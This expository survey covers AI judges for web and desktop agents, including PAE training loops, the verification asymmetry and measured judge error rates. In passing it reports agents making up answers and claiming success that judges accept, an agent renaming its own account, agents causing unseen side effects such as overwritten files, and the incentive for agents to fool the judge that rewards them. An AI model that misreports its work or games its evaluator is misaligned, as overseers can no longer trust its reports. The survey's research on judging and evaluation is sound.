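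Hu and colleagues' experiment gives some indirect evidence that knowing where to look helps. Telling agents where the earlier mistake was and what kind of mistake it was raised recovery rates by up to 20 points. Telling them only that a mistake existed produced about a third of the gain. However, a pointed question can suggest its own answer, and VLMs sometimes say yes when asked about objects that aren't in an image.

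### Learning to verify without learning to generate

A model that can recognise a correct result can't necessarily produce one, even with a better prompt. Razin, Lin and colleagues prove this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*.

Their theorem uses a score that can be computed for any trained language model. Let *π*<sub>ref</sub> be the model before training and *π* the model afterwards. The score of an answer *y* to a question *x* measures how much more probable training has made that answer:

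*r*(*x*, *y*) = *β* ln( *π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) ),

where *β* is a positive constant. The model counts as a verifier with margin *δ* if, for every question, each right answer scores at least *δ* higher than each wrong answer. Let *C*(*x*) be the set of right answers to *x*. The theorem states that a model can be such a verifier even if, for every question,

*π*(*C*(*x*) | *x*) ≤ e<sup>δ/β</sup> · *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*C*(*x*) | *x*).

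Training may have raised the chance of generating a right answer by no more than a constant factor. Suppose that factor is 10 and the original model produces a right answer once in a billion attempts. The trained model can rank every right answer above every wrong one and still produce a right answer no more than once in 100 million attempts.

The proof constructs a model with this property from the original model. It multiplies the probability of every right answer by e<sup>δ/β</sup>, leaves the wrong answers alone, then divides all the probabilities for each question by a number *Z*(*x*) so that they add up to 1. Every right answer then scores *δ* − *β* ln *Z*(*x*) and every wrong answer scores −*β* ln *Z*(*x*), so the difference is exactly *δ*. The multiplication can only increase the total probability, so *Z*(*x*) is at least 1. Dividing by it can't raise any probability, so no right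 answer becomes more than e<sup>δ/β</sup> times as probable as before.

The construction works because the score depends on a ratio of probabilities, while generation depends on the probabilities themselves. A right answer can become ten times more probable even though the model is still extremely unlikely to generate it.

The theorem shows that such a model exists but not that training would find it, so Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small text model, on Hamiltonian cycles. Each example described a network with at least one such cycle and gave two orderings of its nodes, only one of which was a cycle. On new networks, the trained model scored the real cycle higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they asked it to generate cycles, it produced no correct ones, even for the networks it had trained on.

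Choosing the better of two answers is easier than accepting or rejecting a single answer, which is what a judge of web tasks usually has to do. The description of the network also contained everything needed to check the cycle. The result answers an objection to the asymmetry, that good judgment implies a hidden ability to act, but it doesn't show that VLMs judge shopping tasks well.

### When producing is easier than checking

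Checking a result is not always easier than producing it. For example, it is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word and ends. But no algorithm can correctly determine whether an arbitrary program halts in every case.

The example also casts doubt on the usual argument from NP problems. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so checking is easy there by definition. It is commonly believed that some of these problems are hard to solve, but that is a much weaker claim than the general claim that checking is easier than doing.

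One reply is that the person who sets the task doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. They can ask for a program that obviously halts, such as one without loops, and send back anything they can't follow. The same approach works for large numbers that are the product of two primes. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but there is no known fast way to confirm that an arbitrary large number is such a product. If the person who sets the task also requires the two primes, a computer can check them quickly.

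A user who delegates work can make an easily checked result part of the task. For example, the user can ask an agent to sort the phone cases by price and leave the sorted list on the screen, then reject a run that doesn't end with that list showing.

Judging a finished result works less well when the agent has an incentive to fool the judge. Someone who wants a bad program accepted can write one that looks as if it obviously halts. An agent rewarded for convincing a VLM judge is in a similar position, since training favours whatever the judge accepts. A flaw that somebody has pointed out is usually easy to confirm, but having no reported flaws doesn't prove that there are none. The judge also has to be able to send work back, which may not be possible after the agent has paid for something.

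There is some evidence that judging can be harder than producing in practice. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites a result in which language models were better at writing test oracles, the assertions that decide whether a program has behaved correctly, than at classifying which existing ones were correct. One plausible reason is that a model writing an assertion can choose a simple one, while a model judging an assertion has to evaluate whichever one it is given. Similarly, an agent chooses its route through a website, and the judge has to make sense of that route.

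### What makes a task easy to verify

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives five properties that make a task verifiable enough to be good for training AI:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at once.
4. The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by quality.

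According to his "verifier's law", the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to the ease of checking its solutions. As support, he notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI systems have solved most of them. He also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That weakens the evidence, because it leaves few popular benchmarks without them for comparison.

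The phone case task meets some of the criteria. A VLM can check a cart page in seconds, and thousands of pages in parallel. But people may disagree about how opaque a case must be, and judges that accept flawed runs fail the fourth criterion. A pass-or-fail verdict also doesn't rank solutions, although Wei suggests averaging many such verdicts to get a continuous score.

Wei also gives cases where the asymmetry is weak or reversed. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet takes years, far longer than proposing one. His claim that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly is less convincing, because a layperson can confirm that photos load but not that strangers are unable to see private ones.

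His most practical point is that people can make checking easier by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and good tests make code fast to check. For the phone case, someone could go through the shop beforehand and record the cheapest opaque case, so that the judge only has to compare product names. Someone still has to do that search, so preparing the key is worthwhile only if the same task comes up many times. The key also goes out of date when the prices change.

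### Where the asymmetry fails

A judge loses much of its advantage when the relevant state is hidden. A document can look the same on screen whether or not the agent has saved it. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the example of a configuration file that has changed although the screenshot looks the same. They were studying whether desktop agents can return a computer to an earlier state, so comparing screenshots wasn't enough. They also replayed the remaining actions from an earlier successful run, and counted a recovery as successful only if those actions still completed the task. A judge that receives only a recording can't replay actions or open the file, as some verifiers can.

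Comparative claims are hard to judge because each one contains many smaller claims. Suppose a shop has twelve phone cases cheaper than the one the agent chose, and the judge has to classify each as opaque or see-through. If it is right 95% of the time, independently for each case, it gets all twelve right only 54% of the time. This figure assumes that the agent has left the whole list on the screen.

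Side effects are hard to judge for a similar reason, since a judge would have to check the whole system to confirm that nothing else changed. Bang and colleagues mention an agent that tidies a folder as instructed, which looks like a success, but silently overwrites files the user wanted to keep. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent at a simulated company had to get information from a coworker called Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting. A judge could easily tell that the task had failed but might miss the renamed account.

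When a confirmation is lost, retrying can cause a side effect that the final screen doesn't show. Suppose the agent clicks "place order" and the page times out. The order may have gone through anyway, and if the agent tries again, the final screenshot may show one normal confirmation although there are two orders. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials.

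A judge's errors can also compound when a task has many requirements. Suppose a task has eight, and the judge correctly confirms each one 95% of the time when the agent has met it. If the errors are independent and the judge accepts a run only when it confirms all eight, it will accept about 66% of correct runs (0.95<sup>8</sup>). To accept 95% of correct runs, it would have to confirm each met requirement 99.4% of the time.

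Rejecting more runs catches more failures. If the judge mistakes an unmet requirement for a met one 20% of the time, the probability that it accepts a run missing exactly one of the eight requirements is 0.2 × 0.95<sup>7</sup>, or 14%. But Youden's index for such runs is then only 0.52, compared with 0.75 for the same judge on a task with a single requirement.

Some benchmarks average more than eight requirements per task. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), another desktop benchmark, averages 9.2 subgoals that depend on one another, and *OSWorld 2.0* averages 27 checkpoints. If a judge confirmed each correctly completed checkpoint 95% of the time and had to confirm all 27, it would accept only 25% of correct runs.

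As with agents, the formula assumes that errors are independent. If one blurry screenshot causes several of the judge's errors, they fall on the same run, and the judge accepts more correct runs than the formula predicts. A judge that gives one overall verdict instead of checking every requirement also avoids the multiplication, but it may overlook a requirement the agent missed. The desktop judge in Andrade and colleagues' tests accepted 97% of successful runs, but most tasks in those tests, which used the original OSWorld, have a single subgoal. The judge could accept a much lower share of successful runs on tasks with eight or more requirements.

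## Training a web agent with judges that browse worse than it does

Short tasks with few requirements are the easiest to judge. Zhou and colleagues used such tasks in Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE), their December 2024 method for training web agents. In one experiment, a VLM that failed almost every browsing task proposed the practice tasks and judged the agent's attempts, and the agent still improved.

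### How the loop works

PAE has four steps:

1. A proposer, which is a VLM with fixed weights, writes practice tasks. For a well-known website, it receives only the site's name, an example task and a request for 25 more. For a less familiar site, it can also receive screenshots.
2. The agent attempts a sample of these tasks and writes a short piece of reasoning before each action.
3. An evaluator, PAE's name for the judge, receives the task, the last three screenshots and the agent's answer, and returns 1 or 0. Its prompt includes a warning that the agent may well have made the answer up.
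4. The agent learns to imitate the reasoning and actions in the accepted runs. The rejected runs play no part in training.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat with the updated agent. For WebVoyager's live websites, the proposer wrote 100,000 tasks and the agent made 4,096 attempts per round.

Step 4 is called filtered behaviour cloning. With rewards of 0 and 1, it is equivalent to REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, as Zhou and colleagues point out in the 2025 version of the paper. REINFORCE changes the agent's weights in the direction

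E<sub>τ∼π</sub>[ *R*(*τ*) · ∇ ln *π*(*τ*) ],

where *τ* is a run, *π*(*τ*) is the probability of the agent's outputs in that run, and *R*(*τ*) is the verdict. A rejected run has *R* = 0 and drops out. An accepted run has *R* = 1, and the update makes its outputs more probable.

If the agent never succeeds, there are no good runs to imitate. Zhou and colleagues built their agents on LLaVA-1.6, an open VLM. Its 7-billion-parameter version completed 0% of WebVoyager tasks, and its 34-billion-parameter version completed 0.9%. They therefore first trained both versions on all 11,220 runs that Claude 3 Sonnet had made on 85 other websites, although their evaluator accepted only 25% of those runs. This raised the scores to 14.9% and 22.2%.

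They tested the agents on 557 WebVoyager tasks, scored by Claude 3 Sonnet, and on WebArena Easy, scored by scripts. WebArena Easy has 208 tasks on self-hosted map, forum and shopping sites, 100 of which they had rewritten to make them easier. On the original forum and shopping tasks, the LLaVA agent rarely succeeded, and about half of its apparent successes were lucky guesses of "no" or "N/A" on impossible tasks. The WebArena agent also received 3,000 Claude demonstrations from each of the three sites, and started with a success rate of 18.0%.

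With Claude 3 Sonnet as both proposer and evaluator, PAE raised the smaller agent to 22.3% on WebVoyager and 24.6% on WebArena Easy. The larger agent rose from 22.2% to 33.0% on WebVoyager. The smaller agent's rate of made-up answers fell from 37% to 23%, as one would expect if the evaluator was rejecting them. The larger agent mostly got better at carrying out its plans, and its rate of errors such as pressing the wrong button fell from 45% to 21%.

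### Judges that can hardly browse

Claude 3 Sonnet was much better at browsing than the LLaVA agents, so these gains might simply reflect help from a stronger model. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the training of the smaller agent with two sizes of Qwen2-VL, an open VLM, as proposer and evaluator:

| Proposer and evaluator | Its own score, WebVoyager | Its own score, WebArena Easy | Trained agent, WebVoyager | Trained agent, WebArena Easy |
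|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting agent) | – | – | 14.9% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.4% | 7.5% | 21.7% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 22.6% | 23.9% | 23.6% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 42.4% | 36.0% | 22.3% | 24.6% |

When Qwen2-VL-7B proposed the tasks and judged the attempts, the agent gained 6.8 points, almost as much as the 7.4 points it gained with Claude in that role, even though Qwen2-VL-7B itself completed only about one WebVoyager task in 70. How well a model browsed was a poor guide to how much the agent would learn from its tasks and verdicts.

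The WebVoyager gain with Qwen2-VL-7B is about 38 more completed tasks. The agent improved on nine of the 13 sites, most on the calculation site Wolfram Alpha (from 11.9% to 36.4%), and got worse on the other four. The evidence from WebArena Easy is weaker, since a gain of 5.1 points is only about 11 tasks. With Qwen2-VL-72B, the trained agent scored higher than its judge, 26.0% against 23.9%, but the difference is about four tasks.

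Using Claude to score WebVoyager could also inflate the score of an agent trained on Claude's verdicts, because the agent may have learned to produce runs that Claude wrongly accepts. This is less of a concern for the agents trained on Qwen2-VL's verdicts, and it doesn't affect WebArena Easy, where scripts did the scoring.

The agents also improved on 500 tasks from 85 websites where they had not practised. The completion rate rose from 9.1% for the starting agent to 13.7% after training with Qwen2-VL-7B and 16.3% after training with Claude. Zhou and colleagues call these websites unseen, but the Claude demonstrations came from the same 85 sites. The result therefore shows that practice on some sites helps on others, but it doesn't show whether practice helps on sites new to the agent.

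### One verdict for the whole run

Zhou and colleagues also compared three kinds of evaluator on WebArena Easy, all based on Claude 3 Sonnet. The evaluator that gave a single verdict on the outcome worked best.

In the second version, Claude judged whether each step brought the agent closer to its goal, and the agent imitated every approved step. The agent performed worse after this training than before it. Claude described things that weren't on the screen more often when judging steps, and it approved too many of them.

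In the third version, Claude saw three examples of checking functions and then wrote one for each task. These functions often included invented criteria, such as requiring the agent to finish on a web address that didn't exist. Most tasks became impossible to pass, and the agent learned little from them.

Step verdicts may have failed more because of the judge than because of the method. In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a desktop agent with a judge they had fine-tuned to read the whole run and find the first mistake. The agent learned from the actions before that mistake, even in failed runs, and learned to avoid the mistake itself. Agents trained this way, one for each of five applications, completed 32.2% of test tasks, compared with 21.8% for two earlier training methods that used only pass-or-fail verdicts from the same judge. The learning algorithms also differed,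 so the step verdicts may not explain the whole gap.

To check PAE's outcome verdicts, five PhD students reviewed 200 runs from each of several agents, with access to every screenshot and action. Claude's verdict differed from theirs on 8.6% of runs. Differences in the agents' overall success rates were much smaller, 1.7 points on average, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly cancelled out. The full breakdown in Zhou and colleagues' 2025 version is:

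| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans say success | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Humans say failure | 4.2% | 70.8% |

The true positive rate is therefore 82% and the true negative rate 94%. Discarding the rejected runs would raise the share of successes from 25% to 83%, so the agent would mostly imitate good runs. But these figures are based on Claude's verdicts, and Zhou and colleagues report no such comparison for Qwen2-VL-7B, whose reliability matters most for their argument.

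### Other explanations for the gain

Zhou and colleagues conclude that PAE works because VLMs are better at proposing and judging tasks than at completing them, rather than because the agent imitates a stronger model. Their conclusion is plausible, but their experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

Qwen2-VL-7B's browsing score may understate how well it could browse with a little training. LLaVA-7B went from 0% to 14.9% after training on Claude's demonstrations, so much of its initial failure probably came from unfamiliarity with the task and the required action format. Zhou and colleagues don't report how well Qwen2-VL-7B would browse after the same training. If it improved as much as LLaVA-7B did, it would no longer browse worse than the agent it judges. The asymmetry would still be useful to anyone with an untrained model, but it would exist partly because the model had practised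 judging more than browsing.

The agent, by contrast, had already learned from Claude's demonstrations, so the weak evaluator only had to select among behaviours that a much stronger model had helped to teach. The demonstrations included many failed runs, which left bad habits to filter out. The experiment shows that a weak judge can help improve an agent that already has some ability, but not that a weak model can train a good agent from scratch.

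Zhou and colleagues also replaced the proposer and the evaluator together, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from Qwen2-VL-7B's verdicts. Practising on the test sites may have helped on its own. Zhou and colleagues add to the doubt in their discussion of limitations, where they describe open VLMs as unreliable evaluators because the models hallucinate, and say that they had to rely on proprietary ones.

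A control with random verdicts would have helped, but they report none. In theory, random verdicts should teach the agent nothing on average. If the evaluator accepts every run with the same probability *q*, the expected REINFORCE update is

*q* · E<sub>τ∼π</sub>[ ∇ ln *π*(*τ*) ] = 0,

because the probabilities of all possible runs must add up to 1, and the agent can't make all of them more likely at once. This holds exactly only for the first update on a fresh set of runs, and PAE passed over each set several times. An even more useful control would have been a rule that accepts any run in which the agent gives an answer within ten steps. Such a rule contains no judgment about whether the answer is right, but it could still teach an agent to stop wandering.

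Two results suggest that practice alone isn't enough. PAE's overly generous step judge failed, and Sun and colleagues got very different results when they changed the judge but kept the same method for generating tasks. Their agent initially completed 13.0% of OSWorld's tasks in the code editor VS Code. After training with an ordinary Qwen2.5-VL-72B as judge, it completed 10.1% or 11.6%, depending on the learning algorithm. With the fine-tuned judge, a tenth of the size, the same two algorithms gave 23.2% and 34.8%. There are only 23 VS Code tasks, so the small drops mean little, but the ordinary judge clearly produced nothing like the fine-tuned judge's gains.

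The amount of evidence may partly explain why a 72-billion-parameter judge failed here when an older 7-billion-parameter one seemed to work in PAE. When the ordinary 72-billion-parameter judge received all the screenshots from an OSWorld run, only 27% of the runs it accepted were real successes, compared with 42% when it received only the last screenshot. PAE's evaluator had to read only three screenshots and give one verdict.

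Sun and colleagues trained the fine-tuned judge on 860 of GPT-4o's assessments of Chrome tasks, keeping only those that agreed with OSWorld's own scripts. The judge's reliability therefore depended partly on a stronger model and on human-written scripts.

### Proposing is a third ability

A good proposer writes tasks that are possible, useful and neither too easy nor too hard. This is a different skill from completing or judging tasks. For example, a model might accurately judge whether a phone case is in a cart but propose buying a phone case from a shop that sells only books.

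PAE's task proposer is instructed to propose tasks that people could always complete without signing in, and whose success would be clear from the last three screenshots and the answer. It sometimes failed to do so. Given only the name OpenStreetMap, it proposed finding the closest cinema to an address in Chicago and the current showtimes, which the map doesn't contain. Giving the proposer ten screenshots of each site as well raised the trained agent's score on map tasks from 19.5% to 21.7%, but made almost no difference on the simpler forum and shopping tasks.

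In *Towards Internet-Scale Training For Agents*, Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues (2025) tested separately how well models propose tasks. They gave language models the addresses of 100 websites and had people attempt the tasks the models wrote. The people reported completing 89% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's tasks, 85% of GPT-4o's and 75% of Llama 3.1 70B's, compared with 54% of the tasks written by human annotators. The annotators' tasks were about as feasible as the models' on popular sites but much less so on obscure ones, which the annotators didn't know.

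In the same study, models judged runs with 82.6% accuracy, while an agent based on Llama 3.1 70B, which read pages as text, completed 16.7% of tasks, according to the judge. These percentages have different baselines, so comparing them directly can't show that proposing and judging are much easier than browsing. For example, a proposer that always wrote "open the home page" would score 100% for feasibility, but an agent would learn nothing from that task.

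The right difficulty depends on the agent. Many training methods have an agent attempt the same task several times and compare the results, so they learn only when some attempts succeed and others fail. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* on each of *n* independent attempts, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − *p*<sup>n</sup> − (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>.

With four attempts, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is 88% for a task that the agent completes half the time, but only 19% for one that it completes 5% or 95% of the time.

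PAE's proposer had no information about how the agent was doing, but newer proposers often do. *Trace2World* (2026) trains agents in reconstructed apps and compares the same task generator with and without feedback on the agent's results. The agent had usefully mixed results on 77% and 75% of the tasks in two batches written with feedback, compared with 48% and 44% without it. Tasks written with feedback still needed a separate feasibility check, which rejected 77 of the 576 tasks proposed in one round and 90 of 576 in the other.

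Feedback also seems to matter for agents that answer questions by searching text. *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026) tested a question proposer that did not adapt to the agent. Training on its questions improved the agent's general question answering but brought limited gains on questions that needed several searches, and the agent got worse on some benchmarks.

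Knowledge of the software also matters. Sun and colleagues compared three ways of generating tasks, each with two language models and the same judge. The trained agents completed between 27.5% and 43.6% of tasks in VS Code, but only 0% to 12.1% in Celestia, an astronomy program that the models knew much less well. Sun and colleagues' own method did best in Celestia. It keeps a written guide to the software and updates it from descriptions of what changed on screen. For example, after the agent adds a rectangle and a panel of properties appears, the proposer can ask for a red rectangle with 50% transparency.

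*Explorer-Zero* (2026) takes a different approach, in which the proposer has to carry out its own task before the agent attempts it. The proposer explores, chooses a goal and works towards it, and the state it reaches becomes the reference for checking the agent's attempt. If the agent's estimated success rate on the task is *p̂*, the part of the proposer's reward that depends on difficulty is

1 − |2*p̂* − 1|,

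which is 1 when the agent succeeds half the time and 0 when it always succeeds or always fails. This design doesn't need a VLM judge. But it also gives up the advantage that PAE was built on, because the proposer can no longer set tasks that it is unable to complete itself.

### From web pages to desktops

PAE's scores are now out of date. The best agent trained with PAE completed a third of WebVoyager's short tasks, and the strongest model in the comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed about half. By 2026, benchmarks such as OSWorld 2.0 had tasks that take hundreds of actions. PAE is still useful for its comparisons between judges and for its training loop, which other researchers soon applied to desktop software.

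*ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to propose desktop tasks and Qwen2.5-VL-32B to judge whether the agent had completed them. The agent, based on the 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS model, practised first on the generated tasks and then on the OSWorld test tasks themselves, with the VLM's judgments in place of the official scores. Its overall OSWorld score rose from 17.7% to 20.2%. Practice on generated tasks alone raised the score by only half a percentage point, which is well within the variation between runs.

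That small change combines a gain on possible tasks with a loss on impossible ones. OSWorld includes 30 impossible tasks, which an agent passes by reporting that they can't be done. On the possible tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 11.3% to 14.7% with generated tasks and to 15.8% with both stages. The published rates imply that its success rate on the impossible tasks fell from about 90% to about 70% after both stages. Yang and colleagues suggest that the judge didn't know the software well enough to recognise impossible tasks, and that wrongly accepted runs made the agent overconfident. They had already added impossible tasks to the training set to limit the problem.

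Yang and colleagues also varied the proposer and the judge separately, which PAE had not done. The full method reached 27.2% on a smaller set of tasks in a browser, an email program and a video player. Removing the example tasks from the proposer's prompt lowered this to 22.3%, and asking for one task at a time instead of ten lowered it to 24.1%.

The evidence given to the judge also affected the trained agent's score. PAE's evaluator received the agent's answer, but Yang and colleagues found that the agent's statements misled their judge. With these statements and a single vote, the trained agent scored 24.0%. Removing the statements raised the score to 25.6%, and also requiring four unanimous votes raised it to 27.2%. The four-vote judge accepted only about half of the real successes, but fewer of the runs it accepted were failures.

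SEAgent's gains were much larger. Sun and colleagues distilled its five specialist agents into one model and trained it further, which raised success on the five applications from 11.3% to 34.5%. People completed 74.5%. However, when they started from UI-TARS-1.5, a newer version whose training had already targeted OSWorld, they report only moderate gains on that benchmark, but the same model improved from 4.9% to 11.5% in Celestia. Practice on self-proposed tasks seems to help most with software the agent doesn't already know.

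Several projects in 2026 still had models write the tasks but gave the proposer more information. In *BrowserForge* (2026), the proposer receives a live page's screenshot, address, title and a text description of its elements, and its prompt rules out tasks that require an account or a payment. *MobileForge* (2026), which covers phone apps, uses a single prompt to have the model assess whether the last task was reasonable and whether the agent completed it, and then write three to eight new ones. A misunderstanding of an app could therefore affect both the verdict and the next tasks.

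Other projects reuse tasks proposed in earlier work. *WebGym* (2026) includes PAE's WebVoyager tasks in a larger training collection and adds a written grading guide for each task. *Weblica* (2026) collects training runs on a later version of Trabucco and colleagues' tasks and filters the runs with GPT-4o. GPT-4o also supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning, and its verdicts agree with people's 88% of the time.

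Later systems have also gone back to model-written checks, which failed in PAE. In the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), strong models create the task, the software environment and a program that inspects the resulting files or database. A model that has set up the environment has less need to guess which web address or file should exist at the end. A VLM also judges runs, because a program can reliably check the outcomes of only some tasks. According to the survey *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026), the desktop system EvoCUA also generates each task together with a program to check it.

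*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) proposes that agents should eventually choose their own tasks and check their own results, so that an external model's ability no longer limits what they can learn. Its current version still relies on an external judge. An agent that judged its own work could improve at completing tasks and judging them together, but its judging mistakes would affect its training without any independent check.

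## How accurately models judge web and desktop tasks

An agent trained with a VLM judge can learn from the judge's mistakes, so the judge's error rate matters. Early tests on web tasks suggested that a VLM could judge about as well as a person. Later tests used stronger agents, whose failures are harder to spot, and most judges accepted far too many of them as successes.

### From 85% agreement to 70% precision

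*WebVoyager* (2024) used GPT-4V, an early VLM from OpenAI, both as a web agent and as the judge of its own runs. Human evaluators found that the agent completed 59.1% of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. On a subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4V's verdicts matched the human verdicts 85.3% of the time when it received the agent's answer and every screenshot. The kappa was 0.70, about the same as among the three human annotators before they discussed their disagreements. With only the last screenshot, agreement fell to 75.3%.

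A judge that always answered "success" would have been right about 59% of the time, so GPT-4V was a useful judge. But many failures were probably easy to recognise. The agent could take at most 15 steps, and 44% of its failures came from getting stuck, most often by running out of steps before it had an answer.

The same judging method did worse on newer agents. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) tested it on six of them and found relatively low agreement with human judgments, mainly because the agents' final answers contained made-up claims that the judge accepted. Agreement also fell as the runs got longer.

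*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test, covering 12 judges and 1,302 runs from five benchmarks by agents built on four different models. Six experts on web agents labelled the runs. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, reached 69.8% precision and accepted 83% of the successes. The benchmarks' own scripts were more precise, at 84%, but accepted only 56% of the successes. One script rejected an answer that named Acadia National Park in a full sentence because it accepted only the name itself.

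A precision of 70% is more impressive when most runs fail, because a judge can reach it only by rejecting most of the failures. The experts judged about 27% of the runs on the three largest benchmarks to be successes, and the published rates imply that the GPT-4o judge rejected about 85% of the failures there. But its mistakes were unevenly spread across agents. On WebArena, it accepted 53% of the runs by an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL, although only 33% had succeeded. It therefore ranked that agent slightly above the GPT-4o agent, which had succeeded in 42% of its runs.

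These judges also received the agent's written reasoning, and they tended to accept it. In one run, the task was to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened one from the first row and wrote that it was in the right position, and the judge agreed. In another, the agent had to buy a box of cereal but only added it to the cart, and the judge stated that the agent had purchased it. When Lù and colleagues withheld the final page from a GPT-4o mini judge, its precision fell only from 64.5% to 60.7%, so its verdicts apparently relied heavily on the agent's own account.

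### Agreement bias

Andrade and colleagues found that judges accept too many failed runs even when they don't see the agent's reasoning, which can mislead them. They tested judges on about 1,300 runs, one for each task in VisualWebArena and OSWorld. The VisualWebArena agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, succeeded on 47% of tasks, and the OSWorld agent, UI-TARS-1.5, succeeded on 22%.

Each judge received the task and the whole run as a series of screenshots and actions, with marks showing what the agent had clicked. It could answer "success", "partial success" or "failure", and Andrade and colleagues counted partial success as failure. They compared the verdicts with the benchmarks' scripts, after repairing the ones for VisualWebArena. These are the results for eight of the judges:

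| Judge | TPR, both benchmarks | TNR, both benchmarks | TNR, VisualWebArena | TNR, OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96% | 34% | 26% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 40% | 31% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 44% | 42% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 47% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% | 52% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 92% | 64% | 55% | 73% |
| o4-mini, thinking | 88% | 71% | 59% | 83% |
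| GPT-5, thinking | 86% | 78% | 71% | 86% |

"Thinking" means that the model generates a long chain of reasoning before its answer, which it has learned to do in training.

Every judge in the study accepted more runs than had succeeded. Andrade and colleagues measure this gap by subtracting the percentage of runs that succeeded from the percentage the judge accepted. The gap was 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for GPT-5.

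The stronger judges were stricter, rejecting more successes as well as more failures, but they were also better at telling the two apart. Youden's index rises from 0.30 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.64 for GPT-5, and a change in strictness alone would be unlikely to produce that increase. Some of the successes they rejected were also questionable. For example, the scripts pass an agent that buys the first search result and happens to get the right item.

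The high error rates don't seem to come from a badly designed judge. Andrade and colleagues' basic Gemini 2.5 Flash judge reached 73% precision on AgentRewardBench's VisualWebArena runs, better than any judge Lù and colleagues had tested there. About 29% of those runs had succeeded. The stronger agent succeeded in 47% of its runs, which should make precision higher, but the judge's TPR and TNR on those runs imply a precision of only 60%. The stronger agent's failures must have been considerably harder to recognise.

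### Reasoning and voting

Asking a judge to reason before giving its verdict might seem an obvious remedy. Another is to ask several times and take the most common answer. Andrade and colleagues tried both with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Version of the judge | TPR, VisualWebArena | TNR, VisualWebArena | TPR, OSWorld | TNR, OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 91% | 44% | 97% | 60% |
| Written reasoning first | 90% | 47% | 97% | 63% |
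| Reasoning, "success" or "failure" only | 90% | 36% | 99% | 61% |
| Reasoning, most common of 8 verdicts | 92% | 48% | 97% | 62% |
| Thinking | 90% | 55% | 95% | 73% |
| Thinking, most common of 8 verdicts | 91% | 55% | 95% | 71% |

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning, raised the TNR by only three points. The model often used the extra text to justify a wrong verdict. Thinking helped more, but the judge still accepted 45% of the failures in VisualWebArena. Removing the "partial success" option made things worse, perhaps because the judge had been using it for flawed runs that it would otherwise have passed.

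Voting works only if the judge is right more often than it is wrong. Suppose each verdict on a failed run is correct with probability *q*, independently of the others. With an odd number *n* of verdicts, the majority is correct with probability

Σ<sub>k > n/2</sub> C(*n*, *k*) *q*<sup>k</sup>(1 − *q*)<sup>n−k</sup>,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* verdicts. If *q* is above one half, this probability approaches 1 as *n* grows. If *q* is below one half, it approaches 0. Andrade and colleagues sampled 7,280 verdicts on the VisualWebArena runs and found that verdicts on failed runs were correct 48% of the time. At that rate, nine independent votes would give the right answer 45% of the time, and 99 votes only 35%.

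The formula assumes that all failures are equally hard to recognise, which they probably aren't. With thinking enabled, 55% of the sampled verdicts on failed runs were correct. Nine independent votes would raise that to 62% if every failure had the same chance of being caught, but voting left the TNR at 55%. The judge seems to accept some failures nearly every time and reject others nearly every time, so repeating the question doesn't help much.

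The votes still contain useful information. Andrade and colleagues used 605 labelled runs to fit a rule for the share of "success" verdicts needed to accept a run. With this rule, the judge rejected 68% of failures in the remaining runs, compared with 40% under majority voting, but accepted only 77% of successes, compared with 93%. Someone also had to label the 605 runs, which is work a VLM judge is supposed to save.

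Rewording the request didn't remove the bias either. Andrade and colleagues tried 28 scoring templates, with numerical scales, reordered options and an "uncertain" answer that the judge rarely chose. When they asked for a confidence score from 1 to 10, the judge gave 74% of the runs a score in the top range, although only about 47% had succeeded. Giving the judge a web search tool made no real difference.

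Andrade and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from earlier training, when models may have learned from people's approval to agree rather than to be accurate. They didn't test this explanation, but they found that the judge could often describe what a good run should look like. Having it do so before it saw the attempt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's TNR from 55% to 76%.

### The same model as agent and judge

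In VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the agent and one of the judges, so its success at completing the tasks can be compared with its accuracy in judging them.

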